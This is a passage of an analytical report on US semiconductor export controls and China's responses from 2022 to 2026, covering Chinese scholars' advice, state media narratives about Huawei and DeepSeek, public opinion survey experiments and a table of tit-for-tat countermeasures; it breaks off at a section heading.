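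Later optimists had more evidence to draw on. In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that China could get around the controls with open-source designs and with packaging, which joins several weaker chips so that they work as one (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Ren had good reason to sound confident, since Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Peking University researcher He Pengyu wrote that catching up was "only a matter of time" if China stayed politically independent and supported both older and advanced chips (He, 2025, *Why China is winning the chip war*). China already met both conditions, and the forecast has no date, so it is hard to disprove.

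### Counting the damage

People closer to the factories were gloomier. ChinaTalk found many independent Chinese commentators who said the October 2022 controls might be devastating. Semiconductor Bellwether, a leading WeChat account on the chip industry, advised factories to stop trying to make 7-nanometre chips, which required American tools, and to expand production of much older chips. It estimated that Chinese-owned factories accounted for just 5% of world production. In its view, China's main problem was now a lack of Chinese machines to make advanced chips, rather than a lack of knowledge about them.

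Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee, published a harsher assessment early in 2023, which Zhang and Welch (2023) translated in *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*. Wu expected China to need at least five years, even if everything went perfectly, to make 28-nanometre chips using only Chinese equipment for every step except lithography. With lithography included, he thought 2030 was the earliest possible date. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips by mixing Chinese and foreign machines, so after years of national effort, a fully Chinese production line would still make less advanced chips than they already could.

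Wu accepted that an embargo could speed up Chinese research. He worried more that "ignorant wolf-warrior thinking" (the term comes from a series of patriotic action films) would carry China past a point of no return. He was calling for China to keep quiet until it was strong enough to strike a decisive blow, not for friendship with the United States.

Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the Chinese research firm ICwise, proposed something closer to a policy for reducing tension. When Japan and the Netherlands were about to join the American controls, some Japanese politicians predicted that China would certainly retaliate. Gu thought some retaliation was necessary but warned against cutting China off from foreign suppliers "in a fit of rage", because that would only strengthen Washington's alliances. Chinese factories still needed Dutch and Japanese machines for older chips, and their makers still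 wanted to sell them. Gu suggested subsidising friendly foreign firms that brought better technology to China and punishing hostile ones strictly according to law.

After reports that Washington had stopped granting licences to supply Huawei, the magazine Caijing examined the company's dependence on American parts product by product. It found that Huawei still needed Qualcomm chips for its phones and Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips for its computers. American parts had made up more than 20% of the value of its large mobile-network stations in 2020, but Huawei could make small ones almost entirely from Chinese parts.

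Frank assessments can also be too pessimistic. In August 2023, seven months after Caijing's warning, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting Beijing at the time. In CSIS's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, Triolo cites sources who said Huawei had objected to the release but gave way to pressure "from the highest levels". Triolo expected Chinese companies to hide their progress because advertising it could bring new restrictions.

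According to Triolo, Chinese chip companies would all prefer to stay in the global industry. They also doubt that the American "small yard" is small, so they keep their foreign links while investing in replacements. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, takes a similar position. In a 2025 speech that Caixin published as *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era*, he presented disruptive innovation as China's way forward, but in January 2026 he supported importing Nvidia's H200, according to Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026), which describes him as highly influential with policymakers.

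### What four scholars recommend

Wang Jisi and Jia Qingguo of Peking University, Da Wei of Tsinghua and Wu Xinbo of Fudan are among the best-known Chinese advocates of stable relations with the United States. Three of them nevertheless describe American policy as at least partly containment. They differ from scholars such as Li Yan mainly over what China can do about it.

Wu Xinbo makes the most specific proposal. *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu 2025), published in the American journal Foreign Affairs, proposes that China buy more American goods while Washington loosens its export controls and takes civilian companies, including Huawei, off the Entity List. The article adds that if Washington also let more technology flow to China, Beijing could limit its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and weapons. Wu's proposal covers only civilian companies,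 so the United States could keep restricting military ones. But the two governments would have to agree on which companies are civilian, and American officials consider Huawei a security threat.

In a February 2025 interview translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Jia Qingguo said that China should hold firm on Taiwan, negotiate over trade and answer sanctions selectively, according to its own interests. On chips, he wanted China to speed up research to remove its weaknesses. He also wanted it to build up its strengths, so that when others restricted it, "we can in turn restrict them".

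A year later, in *A rare opening for steadier China–U.S. relations in 2026*, Jia Qingguo argued that American measures often come from agencies pursuing broad strategic goals without direct orders from political leaders. His examples included the affiliates rule of September 2025. He recommended an unofficial channel between the two leaders so that each side could explain actions the other might see as deliberate provocation.

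Da Wei alone questions the containment reading itself. He notes that China kept making technological breakthroughs despite the chip controls, and concludes that a confident China can worry less about American pressure and more about its own economic policy. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship*, Da (2025) writes that Beijing could then reconsider whether the United States is really determined to stop its rise. He doesn't expect free trade in technology to return, and wants the two governments to define where their economies should mix and where they should stay separate. He suggests, for example, that China invest in American electric-car and battery factories, which would make the two countries' dependence on each other more equal.

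Wang Jisi, the oldest and most eminent of the four, offers the least detailed plan. At a Beijing forum in June 2025, he opposed the idea that China should try to be fully self-reliant, and said it was much easier for Washington to negotiate over trade or technology than over Taiwan (Wang Jisi, *Between Trust and Tension*, 2025). This suggests that he thinks deals on chips are possible. But he also expected relations to get worse before they got better. By December he was warning about America's "pursuit of containment" in economics as well as geopolitics, according to The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025).

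### Why they advise patience

These scholars and analysts generally assume that time is on China's side, a belief that gives China little reason to risk a fight. In September 2025 Wu Xinbo predicted that once China had a bigger economy than America and had mastered chips and lithography, Washington would have to accept that containment had failed. He compared this to Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972, after two decades of American hostility (China Focus' *China’s Strength*, 2025).

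They also expect American pressure to weaken from within. An Asia Times op-ed written in Beijing soon after the October 2022 controls noted that the Commerce Department had approved most licence applications under earlier restrictions. It predicted that chip companies would lobby hard for exceptions, argued that the supply chain was too international for Washington to police, and questioned whether Japan, South Korea and Germany would go along. It still predicted that the gaps in the controls would be too small to spare China's chip industry "significant hardship". It also blamed the "US establishment" for starting the war in Ukraine and warned that it might try something similar over Taiwan.

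By May 2026 Wu Xinbo thought the commercial pressure was working. In interviews that Yuxuan Jia translated in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (2026), he said American technology companies feared losing the Chinese market for good, and that their fear would push Washington to relax some restrictions. He still expected China to rely mainly on its own innovation.

The other reason for patience is that an angry response could help Washington make its case. Gu worried about driving Japan and the Netherlands closer to the United States. Wang Jisi fears something larger. In an essay discussed in Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin*, he and the American scholar Mike Lampton argue that the rivalry has begun to reinforce itself, and that the greatest danger is a war neither government intends. Their argument is close to the spiral model, and it implies that Chinese restraint can do some good even if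 American policy really is hostile.

Da Wei offers some evidence that US-China relations can recover. In the Tsinghua annual report *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025), he counts five periods of serious tension since 2018. The first three lasted 22, 35 and nine months, and the two in 2025 lasted about a month each. He credits the quick recoveries partly to "mutually assured disruption", meaning that each country can now seriously damage the other's supply chains.

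But better relations have not ended the chip controls. Washington tightened them soon after the Lima summit and announced the remote access rule just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi again. Da's figures show that the two governments have become quicker at calming a crisis, but not that calm makes Washington give up restrictions it considers important.

### Does time favour China?

Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers at home, but the United States may still be pulling further ahead in computing power. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an American analysis that argues for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on these assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output would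 grow faster. The 2026 figure also looks generous, since IDC's count of Huawei's shipments in China for early 2026 points to far fewer than two million a year.

The most advanced chips are even harder for China to make. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines there, which should in principle keep Chinese factories from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Patience may still work if China eventually builds such machines itself, but it does little for a company that needs to train an AI model this year.

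Steady growth could also provoke more restrictions, if Shen and Mo are right that American officials impose them out of anxiety about China's rise. Wu Xinbo answers that Washington will adapt once China is strong enough, but his comparison with Nixon is weak. Wu himself writes in Foreign Affairs that Nixon wanted help against the Soviet Union and a way out of the Vietnam War. China in 1972 was also far too poor to threaten America's economic lead, which would not be true of a China that could make the best chips.

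### Have the controls loosened as they expected?

The scholars who predicted bargaining were partly right. In January 2025 Li Zheng of the think tank CICIR expected the new Trump administration to tighten export controls but thought its pragmatism might ease pressure in some sectors, according to China-US Focus' *US-China Rivalry*. That fairly describes what followed, including the reversals over the H20 and chip design software. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* observes that Washington no longer treats the controls as non-negotiable.

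It is less clear that commercial lobbying caused the American retreat. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes the retreat to alarm over China's rare-earth controls. Wu Xinbo similarly told a Chinese magazine that those controls had changed the contest in a single move (Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point*, 2026). Lobbying probably helped, since Nvidia badly wanted to sell. But if the rare-earth threat mattered more, the case supports Jia Qingguo's advice to build counter-pressure more than Hu's advice to carry on as usual.

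Some of the early calm may have come from a lack of good alternatives, which makes restraint easier to recommend. In July 2023, China's ambassador said that his government could not "simply sit idly by", but experts told SCMP that Beijing had few good ways to respond (*Envoy warns China will ‘definitely’ respond to US tech curbs*).

Bargaining also works only if Beijing wants what Washington has to offer. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after Trump's state visit in May 2026 that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) inferred that easing them was no longer a top priority for China, which was by then limiting American chips itself. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) noted that American accounts conflicted, with one holding that the subject "did come up". It described Washington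 as torn between selling second-tier chips and worrying that Chinese engineers would get too much out of them. Whether or not the subject came up, permission to buy finished chips had become less valuable to Beijing than Wu's proposed exchange requires, although Beijing still wanted relief on components such as high-bandwidth memory.

Events in 2026 weakened the idea that leaks would make the controls bearable. Renting chips abroad was one of the largest gaps, and both Congress and the administration set out to close it. The House passed its remote access bill in January. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Hold High-Level Calls Ahead of Potential Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) describes other bills that would further restrict chipmaking tools and speed up additions to the Entity List. The remote access rule followed in November. It will surely leak too, but Chinese companies will have to find new routes,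 pay more, and be less sure of still having the computing power next year.

The rule also fits poorly with Jia Qingguo's account of how such measures arise. According to BIS, it came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, so it is hard to attribute to a few Commerce Department officials acting on their own. Trump may still not have paid it much attention, and he could trade it away later.

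### How freely can moderates speak?

Critics of official confidence could speak with some freedom at first. In October 2022, ChinaTalk saw no special effort to police negative comments about the chip controls. By the following February the subject had become more sensitive, and Wu Zihao's essay disappeared from WeChat and other platforms within a day. His offence seems to have been saying that the national effort might leave China further behind, and that people who boasted about it were ignorant. He had not defended the United States or opposed competing with it. Triolo also found people in the industry much harder to interview than in 2021.

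Well-known scholars have more protection, partly because they are close to the state. Wang Jisi sat on the foreign ministry's advisory committee from 2008 to 2016, according to csloh's *Trump and US foreign policy*. Jia Qingguo is on the standing committee of China's main political advisory body, and Wu Xinbo was one of two Chinese scholars at the state banquet for Trump in May 2026. Their access makes their views worth reading, but the risk of losing it may also limit what they say.

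Wang Jisi has been unusually open about the pressure. He told the Beijing forum that people criticise him for failing to see that the United States is bad, something "even a primary school student in China knows". He also said he did not want the American economy to decline, and acknowledged that few in China agreed. He said of communist slogans that people may not believe what they write.

Some of the moderates' arguments are also official policy. China Leadership Monitor, drawing on closed-door meetings with Chinese officials and experts in 2025, lists the principles behind Beijing's response to Trump. The first includes keeping "strategic composure" (战略定力), avoiding a direct collision and persuading the public that long-term trends favour China. When a scholar publishes the same advice, it shows that restraint has support at the top, but it is weak evidence that the scholar reached that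 view independently. Wang Jisi's case against full self-reliance is stronger evidence of independent thinking, because it goes against one of Xi's main goals.

None of the four moderates argues in these works that Washington has a sound military reason for the chip controls. They may all think it has none. But a Chinese scholar who thought otherwise would take a considerable risk by saying so, so their silence doesn't show which view they hold.

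They also adjust to their audience. Wu Xinbo gave his interview to the Chinese magazine, which belongs to a foreign ministry publisher, eleven days before his Foreign Affairs article appeared. In the interview, he said Washington was learning that it could not hold China down. In the article, he told Americans that their country would remain the world's most powerful for the foreseeable future and so need not fear China's rise. Both statements can be true, and he gave each audience the one more likely to reassure it.

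Wu's forecasts changed too. In September 2025 he expected the easing in relations to last two years at most, because he saw containment as a long-term policy of both American parties. In May 2026, two days after the banquet, he called the new stability "strategic and sustainable". The summit had given him some grounds for optimism, but his new assessment also closely followed the summit's official formula, a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

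## What do state media tell the public, and do US restrictions harden its views?

Scholars such as Wu Xinbo write mainly for officials and specialists. Most people in China hear about the chip controls from state news outlets or from commercial sites that copy them. The People's Daily sets the Party's line for the other outlets. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, and the Global Times has both a Chinese and an English edition. Xinhua is the state news agency, and the political scientist Gueorguiev explains in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that other outlets must use its stories, headlines and quotations on official diplomacy instead of writing their own reports.

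State media have more freedom in commentary, where they keep making the same three claims about the controls: America is a bully that fears competition, its blockade hurts America itself, and Chinese engineers break through anyway.

### The frightened bully and the failing blockade

In the first story, American hostility is a response to Chinese success. A People's Daily column argued in 2019 that Washington would treat China much better if China were still poor and backward. On this view, each new restriction is evidence of Chinese progress. When BIS restricted more chipmaking tools in December 2024, the Global Times said Washington had targeted coating, etching and thin-film deposition equipment because Chinese firms were advancing in those fields. That may be partly right, since regulators tend to tighten rules as the target catches up. But some of the strictest controls cover ASML's most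 advanced lithography machines, and lithography is where Chinese companies are furthest behind.

State media commentators also use the word "containment" more freely than the ministries do. That same week, a Global Times editorial, *China's self-strengthening is the best response to all forms of containment* (2024), discussed a warning by Chinese industry associations that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable".

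State media rely heavily on American companies' complaints to argue that the blockade is failing. Global Times' *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026) reported that Microsoft and others had lobbied against a plan to bar imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data as light inside data centres. It concluded that American technology companies are often among the first to suffer when supply chains break. Two days earlier, the People's Daily website had reprinted a Global Times cartoon by Liu Rui, *US self-defeating curbs* (2026).

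In July 2026 China.com.cn, a state news site, published a Chinese-language article whose headline said that America's technology blockade could hardly stop China's development. It cited newspapers in Singapore and Britain, a German broadcaster, a Yale economist and the heads of Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. Foreign sources are useful in such articles because they seem to have no reason to flatter China, but some of these did not fully support the headline. A scholar quoted in the Singapore newspaper thought that restrictions in one market would "not necessarily" stop China. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had opposed a ban on Chinese AI models in the United States, which is a separate issue from chip sales to China.

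### A phone and a chatbot

Huawei's Mate 60 gave state media their best evidence of a breakthrough in 2023. While Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China, someone on Weibo posted a photograph of her with a hashtag about taking her picture with the new phone. In *Domestic tech powers latest Huawei phone*, Zhang (2023) wrote in China Daily that the people spreading the joke were targeting the US government rather than Raimondo. A few days later, China Daily published the editorial *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023). An editorial that TechCentral quoted went further, declaring that America's "extreme suppression has failed" and that the phone foreshadowed how the technology war would end.

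State outlets had help spreading their message. Global Voices' *In China, questions remain ahead of Huawei's launch of Mate 60* (2023) reports that a pro-China influencer, an editor at the state broadcaster CGTN and China's consul general in Belfast all shared a popular cartoon that showed Huawei as a fighter who had beaten the American technology giants and whom the US government then bullied. Meanwhile, technical commentators had examined the phone's chips and concluded that Huawei's supplier had made them with older technology. Both accounts had some truth. Making an advanced chip with older foreign machines was a real achievement, but it didn't show that China could do without those machines.

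DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was even more useful to state media, because ordinary people could try it and foreigners praised it. Global Times named the American policy in its headline, *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation*. Its *What US should grasp from DeepSeek's technological leap* treated bans on DeepSeek at the Pentagon and NASA as signs of American anxiety, and described DeepSeek's success as the ironic "effect" of the blockade. Xinhua (2025) quoted a compliment from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Fudan scholar Yao Xu told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that DeepSeek had broken the logic of a monopoly on computing power (Yao 2025, *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*). In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" (GZERO Media, *How DeepSeek changed China's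 AI ambitions*).

The slogan leaves out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on American chips and that its founder had complained about the embargo. A similar problem arose that May, when China Daily cited a new 3-nanometre phone processor from the electronics company Xiaomi as further proof that the chip war had failed. Xiaomi designed the processor, but TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan.

Some articles were more careful. On the day Xinhua published its piece, China Daily ran a commentary headlined *DeepSeek a breakthrough but bottlenecks remain* (2025).

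### Triumph and caution in 2026

The stories changed little in 2026, although Washington was by then approving some chip sales and Beijing was holding them up. In June the Global Times ran a report on the commerce ministry's latest protest, with a link below it to an article headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation". In August China Daily's *'RAMageddon' fallout* (2026) applied the same argument to the memory chip shortage, crediting US denial of technology with driving China to develop its own.

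November's remote access rule drew mostly official protest. Xinhua quoted the rule's title, which refers to "super intelligence technology", but did not comment on it. The Global Times article on the commerce ministry's response was almost entirely quotation.

Two weeks later, the same newspaper published a franker article, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), which reported that tighter controls could limit China's access to advanced computing. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models "could persist for quite some time", and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Xiang still thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Another analyst expected that a long halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments would speed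 up the switch to Chinese chips.

This optimism is more modest than in 2023, when a single phone was taken as a sign that the technology war would soon be over. That the Global Times ran the article suggests that editors don't have to hide every weakness, as long as the article ends with China adapting. But it ran in the English edition, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese readers see.

### How the hostility grew

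In *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, the political scientist Christopher Carothers tried to measure whether state media have become more hostile overall, which individual articles can't show. He studied four columns on international affairs in the People's Daily, whose commentary has more authority than that of the Global Times. The columns carried nearly 7,000 editorials between 2004 and 2023, and he read all 1,776 that mentioned the United States at least four times. He counted an editorial as anti-American if it criticised the American government or society in broad terms, whether or not the criticism was fair.

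Both the number and the share of such editorials rose sharply from 2018 and 2019. In 2019 and 2020 the four columns carried one every 3.4 days on average. Their tone also became harsher. In September 2023 one editorial accused Washington of abusing controls, building "small courtyards with high walls" and having no intention of competing reasonably.

Carothers sorts the criticism into three narratives. The first, which covers chip controls, is that America is a dangerous hegemon that harms China and other countries. The second concerns racism, gun violence and the power of money in American politics, and the third concerns America's supposed decline. Editorial writers often combine them, arguing for example that Washington tries to contain China because it fears its own decline.

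Carothers gives both foreign and domestic reasons for the increase. Relations had deteriorated as the first Trump administration attacked China in words and policy and Beijing became more assertive. At home, the Party faced an economic slowdown, quiet opposition to Xi's removal of presidential term limits and later the pandemic. In February 2020, when the government was facing criticism for its handling of Covid, state media suddenly began to publish articles about how many Americans die of flu. Carothers argues that such coverage both rallies people against an enemy and invites them to compare the two countries and conclude that the Party governs better.

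The October 2022 controls can't have started the increase, which began at least three years earlier. All three narratives peaked between 2019 and 2022, then eased slightly in 2023, the first full year of the controls. The trade war and the restrictions on Huawei fit the timing much better, but Carothers can't separate their influence from that of the domestic troubles because the two came close together. A later peer-reviewed version, Carothers and Freedman (2025), *America the Failure?*, covers 2003 to 2022 and finds the same three narratives and the same sustained rise since 2018.

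Beijing can also reduce the criticism. Carothers found dips in 2015 and 2017, when Beijing was trying to improve relations, and a smaller one in 2023, when the People's Daily ran a series on cooperation around the time of Xi's meeting with Biden. But this restraint has limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that in November 2026 the commerce ministry threatened retaliation only days before Xi was due to meet Trump, and state media still carried the threat. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Carothers was counting editorials, which newspapers plan, while the ministry was reacting to a rule that Washington had just announced.

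Commentary can become harsher without more of it reaching people. Research summarised in the Mercatus Center's *The Chinese People Are Hearing Less About America* found that the People's Daily carried less foreign news under Xi than under his predecessors. Carothers doesn't know how much readers believe the editorials, but he notes that private media and social media users repeat many of the same themes. He also cites a Tsinghua University survey in which 80% of Chinese respondents blamed the United States and other Western countries for Russia's war in Ukraine. State media may have taught people this view, or may be drawing on resentment that already existed. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) treats official and popular anti-Americanism separately, comparing the People's Daily with posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

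### What happens when people think about US protectionism

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect by comparing the answers of people who are reminded of American restrictions with those of people who aren't. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three such experiments in China, each with about 3,000 online respondents. Respondents said what China should do with its trade policy on a scale from 0 (raise barriers such as tariffs a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). A randomly chosen group first read a sentence saying that the United States had increased its own trade barriers.

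| Survey | Average score without reminder | Average score with reminder | Share wanting higher barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about 5.9 | rose from 13% to 26% |
| July and August 2019 | about 4.3 | about 3.6 | rose from 53% to 68% |
| April and May 2021 | 4.5 | about 3.6 | rose from 52% to 70% |

The one-sentence reminder moved opinion by roughly two-thirds of a point to almost a full point. Most respondents presumably knew about the trade war already, so the reminder mainly made them think about it. For that reason, Steinberg and Tan think their results may understate the effect of US policy.

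In the summer survey, some people read that Washington had raised barriers against all its main trading partners, and others read that it had hit China hardest. The second group was slightly more protectionist, but the difference could be due to chance. Respondents wanted higher barriers even when China wasn't singled out. Also telling them that retaliation would break World Trade Organization rules brought support for open trade back up by 0.4 of a point.

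The results most relevant to chip controls come from two parallel experiments in the 2019 surveys, in which some respondents read a reminder of American restrictions on high-technology products. Those respondents were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Because this reluctance extended to foreign firms in general, it could help a government that wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

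Steinberg and Tan found the same pattern in trade. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States, but this explained only a small part of the fall in support for open trade. Most of the fall reflected a wider turn against openness. Steinberg and Tan call this generalised reciprocity, meaning that people whom one partner has treated badly become less cooperative with everyone. An experiment in Argentina, run after Trump announced tariffs on its steel and aluminium in December 2019, also found that reminders of the tariffs reduced support for open trade.

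Steinberg and Tan give good reasons to doubt that propaganda explains all of the results in China. The People's Daily published far more about trade during the second survey than during the other two, yet the reminder had a similar effect each time. The newspaper also kept praising free trade, even when it backed retaliation. In two of the surveys, people who followed the news more were more favourable to open trade, the opposite of what a simple propaganda effect would produce. However, heavy news consumers reacted more strongly to one reminder, which said that Washington had targeted China.

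The largest change was between surveys, not within the experiments. Average support for open trade among people who got no reminder fell by about two points between April and the summer of 2019, roughly three times the effect of the reminder. During those months, Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List. The surveys had different respondents, so other differences between the samples may explain part of the fall, though it remained after Steinberg and Tan adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics. Support had barely recovered two years later, but Biden had kept the tariffs in place, so this doesn't show how Chinese opinion would respond if Washington eased its restrictions.

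### National feeling and faith in diplomacy

Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either competition with the US in AI or US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked how willing the users were to share personal data with private companies and with central and local government. Both reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies.

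Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason, because men and university graduates reacted most strongly, but this evidence is indirect. The reminders also made people more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI, so some may simply have thought that sharing would help. Either way, respondents were offering to give up some privacy for a national contest, which goes further than wanting a tariff, though agreeing in a survey is easier than handing over medical records.

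Gueorguiev's surveys suggest that the public is calmer. He questioned about 3,000 internet users in April 2021 and about 2,500 that autumn. He defined a hawk as someone pessimistic about diplomacy, rather than someone who dislikes America. In the first survey, 72% called the relationship competitive but manageable, 14% thought the two countries were incompatible and destined for conflict, and 14% thought them compatible. About 79% saw the tensions as mainly economic. In both surveys, more than four in five respondents thought arguments for future cooperation were worth hearing.

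They were calm despite distrusting American motives. When Gueorguiev asked why Western governments criticise China, close to 60% chose fear of China's rise, another 25% chose a desire to contain it, and only about 2% chose a desire for a more liberal China. These answers match the state media story of a frightened bully, but some of the match was built into the question, because Gueorguiev had drawn up the possible answers partly from Chinese media reports.

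He also tested whether rhetoric could harden opinion. Some respondents read Xi's confident slogan that the East is rising and the West declining, while others read an appeal for mutual respect or a call to resist moral attacks from abroad. Their views of the rivalry were much the same whichever message they read. In another experiment, respondents read that Western governments criticise China's human rights record, that they criticise its economic policies, or that they mix criticism with praise. The version they read changed how some respondents explained Western motives, but had little effect on their outlook for relations.

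Gueorguiev concludes from this that hawkishness reflects attitudes inside China more than outside pressure. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion. Every respondent read about some kind of criticism, so it could compare kinds of criticism but couldn't show how people would answer without any. It also tested only verbal pressure. Gueorguiev himself expects broad sanctions to provoke a nationalist backlash if people see them as an attempt to contain China's economy, and thinks narrow sanctions with a fixed duration would do less damage. The October 2022 controls applied to the whole country and had no end date.

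The three sets of results measure different attitudes, which makes them easier to reconcile. The same person could want higher tariffs after reading about American protectionism, let a Chinese AI company use their data out of patriotism, and still expect the two governments to avoid a serious conflict. Resentment of American policy and confidence in diplomacy can even have the same source. Gueorguiev found that people who were more satisfied with their own government were less hawkish, perhaps because they trusted it to handle the United States and saw no need to hurry.

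If he is right, state media may be having a mixed effect. They give people reason to distrust American assurances by portraying the US as a frightened bully, but also reason to wait by saying the blockade is failing. None of the experiments tested this directly. Gueorguiev's first survey offers slight evidence that belief in containment matters. People who thought the West wanted to contain China were less open to cooperation than those who thought it was merely afraid, by about 0.05 points on a four-point scale.

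### How much can the surveys tell us?

The surveys by Steinberg and Tan and by Gueorguiev predate the October 2022 controls. Their respondents had lived through the tariffs and the campaign against Huawei, but not countrywide chip restrictions, DeepSeek or the bargaining of 2025 and 2026. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to American economic pressure in general than of current opinion on chips.

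The samples were also disproportionately young and well educated. In Gueorguiev's first survey, almost two-thirds of respondents were 30 or younger, and about 71% had a university degree, compared with 19% of Chinese internet users. Steinberg and Tan's respondents were also younger and better educated than the population, but that may matter less for their findings, because the reminders had similar effects on people of different ages, incomes and education levels. The only clear exception was that older people reacted more strongly in their first survey.

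Self-censorship is harder to correct for. Gueorguiev explains that Chinese internet users run less risk by posting something aggressive than by calling for engagement, so online debate looks more hawkish than the public is. Anonymous surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it. Self-censorship distorts a plain percentage, such as the 72% who thought the rivalry manageable, more than it distorts an experiment, because if people in both groups adjust their answers by about the same amount, the difference between the groups changes little.

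Even a perfect survey would not show how much public opinion affects Chinese policy. Steinberg and Tan think it has some influence. In 2018 the government asked the public how it should respond to Trump's tariffs, then said it had public support when it retaliated. But leaders who already intended to retaliate would also have had reason to collect and advertise public support.

The Party also has considerable control over when the public gets angry. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes the Party's doctrine of "public opinion channelling" (舆论引导), which officials carry out through government statements, prominent commentators and looser or tighter censorship. In 2017, during a standoff with India over a Himalayan road, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and state media warned that the public was losing patience. In 2020, when dozens of soldiers died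 in clashes on the same border, Beijing tried to limit what the public learned about them. The amount of anger in Chinese media is therefore a poor measure of how serious a dispute is or how far Beijing is willing to take it.

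## Have US controls and Chinese countermeasures fed on each other?

Beijing's countermeasures are better evidence of its intentions than its protests are, because China usually has to give something up to impose them, and they can be dated. If US controls and Chinese countermeasures have fed on each other, each US move should provoke a Chinese one, which should in turn provoke another US move. Chinese retaliation alone would not show that Washington was also responding to Beijing.

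The table pairs the main US moves since October 2022 with China's responses. A response is classed as proportionate if it did roughly no more economic harm than the US move, and as larger if it threatened more. These classifications are rough, and Chinese scholars dispute the one for October 2025.

| US move | China's main answer | Delay | Size of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | WTO complaint, then a ban on some purchases from Micron | Two months, then more than seven | None at first, then proportionate |
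| US diplomacy leading to Dutch tool controls, June 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Three days | Proportionate |
| Tighter chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Export licences for graphite | Three days | Proportionate |
| Controls on memory and tools, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling certain minerals to the US | One day | Proportionate, later reversed in part |
| Guidance on Huawei chips, then curbs on design software, May 2025 | Rare earth squeeze | Days | Larger, later eased |
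| 23 Chinese companies added to the Entity List, 12 September 2025 | Trade investigations into US chips | One day | Proportionate |
| Affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Worldwide rare earth controls | Ten days | Larger, later reversed |
| Guidance on Chinese companies abroad, 31 May 2026 | Protest | Four days | None |
| Remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | One day | None by late November |

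### Slow answers and few tools

China's first formal action against the October 2022 controls was a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December. The complaint did the United States almost no harm, because Washington holds that the WTO cannot judge national security measures, and its appeals body had not functioned since 2019.

China took longer to respond more forcefully. On 31 March 2023 its internet regulator began a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and on 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Beijing could restrict Micron with little disruption at home because South Korean and Chinese companies made similar chips. The review began on the day Japan announced its controls on chipmaking tools, so Beijing may also have been warning America's allies.

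China's countermeasures became faster before they became more severe. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its own controls on chipmaking tools, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. On 20 October, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, China announced a licence requirement for some kinds of graphite, a battery material. China produces most of the world's supply of all three materials. Neither measure banned exports, and Chinese officials continued to approve some sales.

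The simpler explanation for this mild start is that China had few ways to retaliate without hurting itself, though a believer in the deterrence model could credit American firmness. The idea of cutting off rare earths was already familiar. In May 2019 the Renmin University scholar Jin Canrong, writing in the Global Times, put it first among China's three trump cards in the trade war. But China lacked a working system for doing it selectively. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that China adopted an Export Control Law in 2020, closely modelled on the American system, and began using licences for particular raw materials in 2023.

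### One day in December

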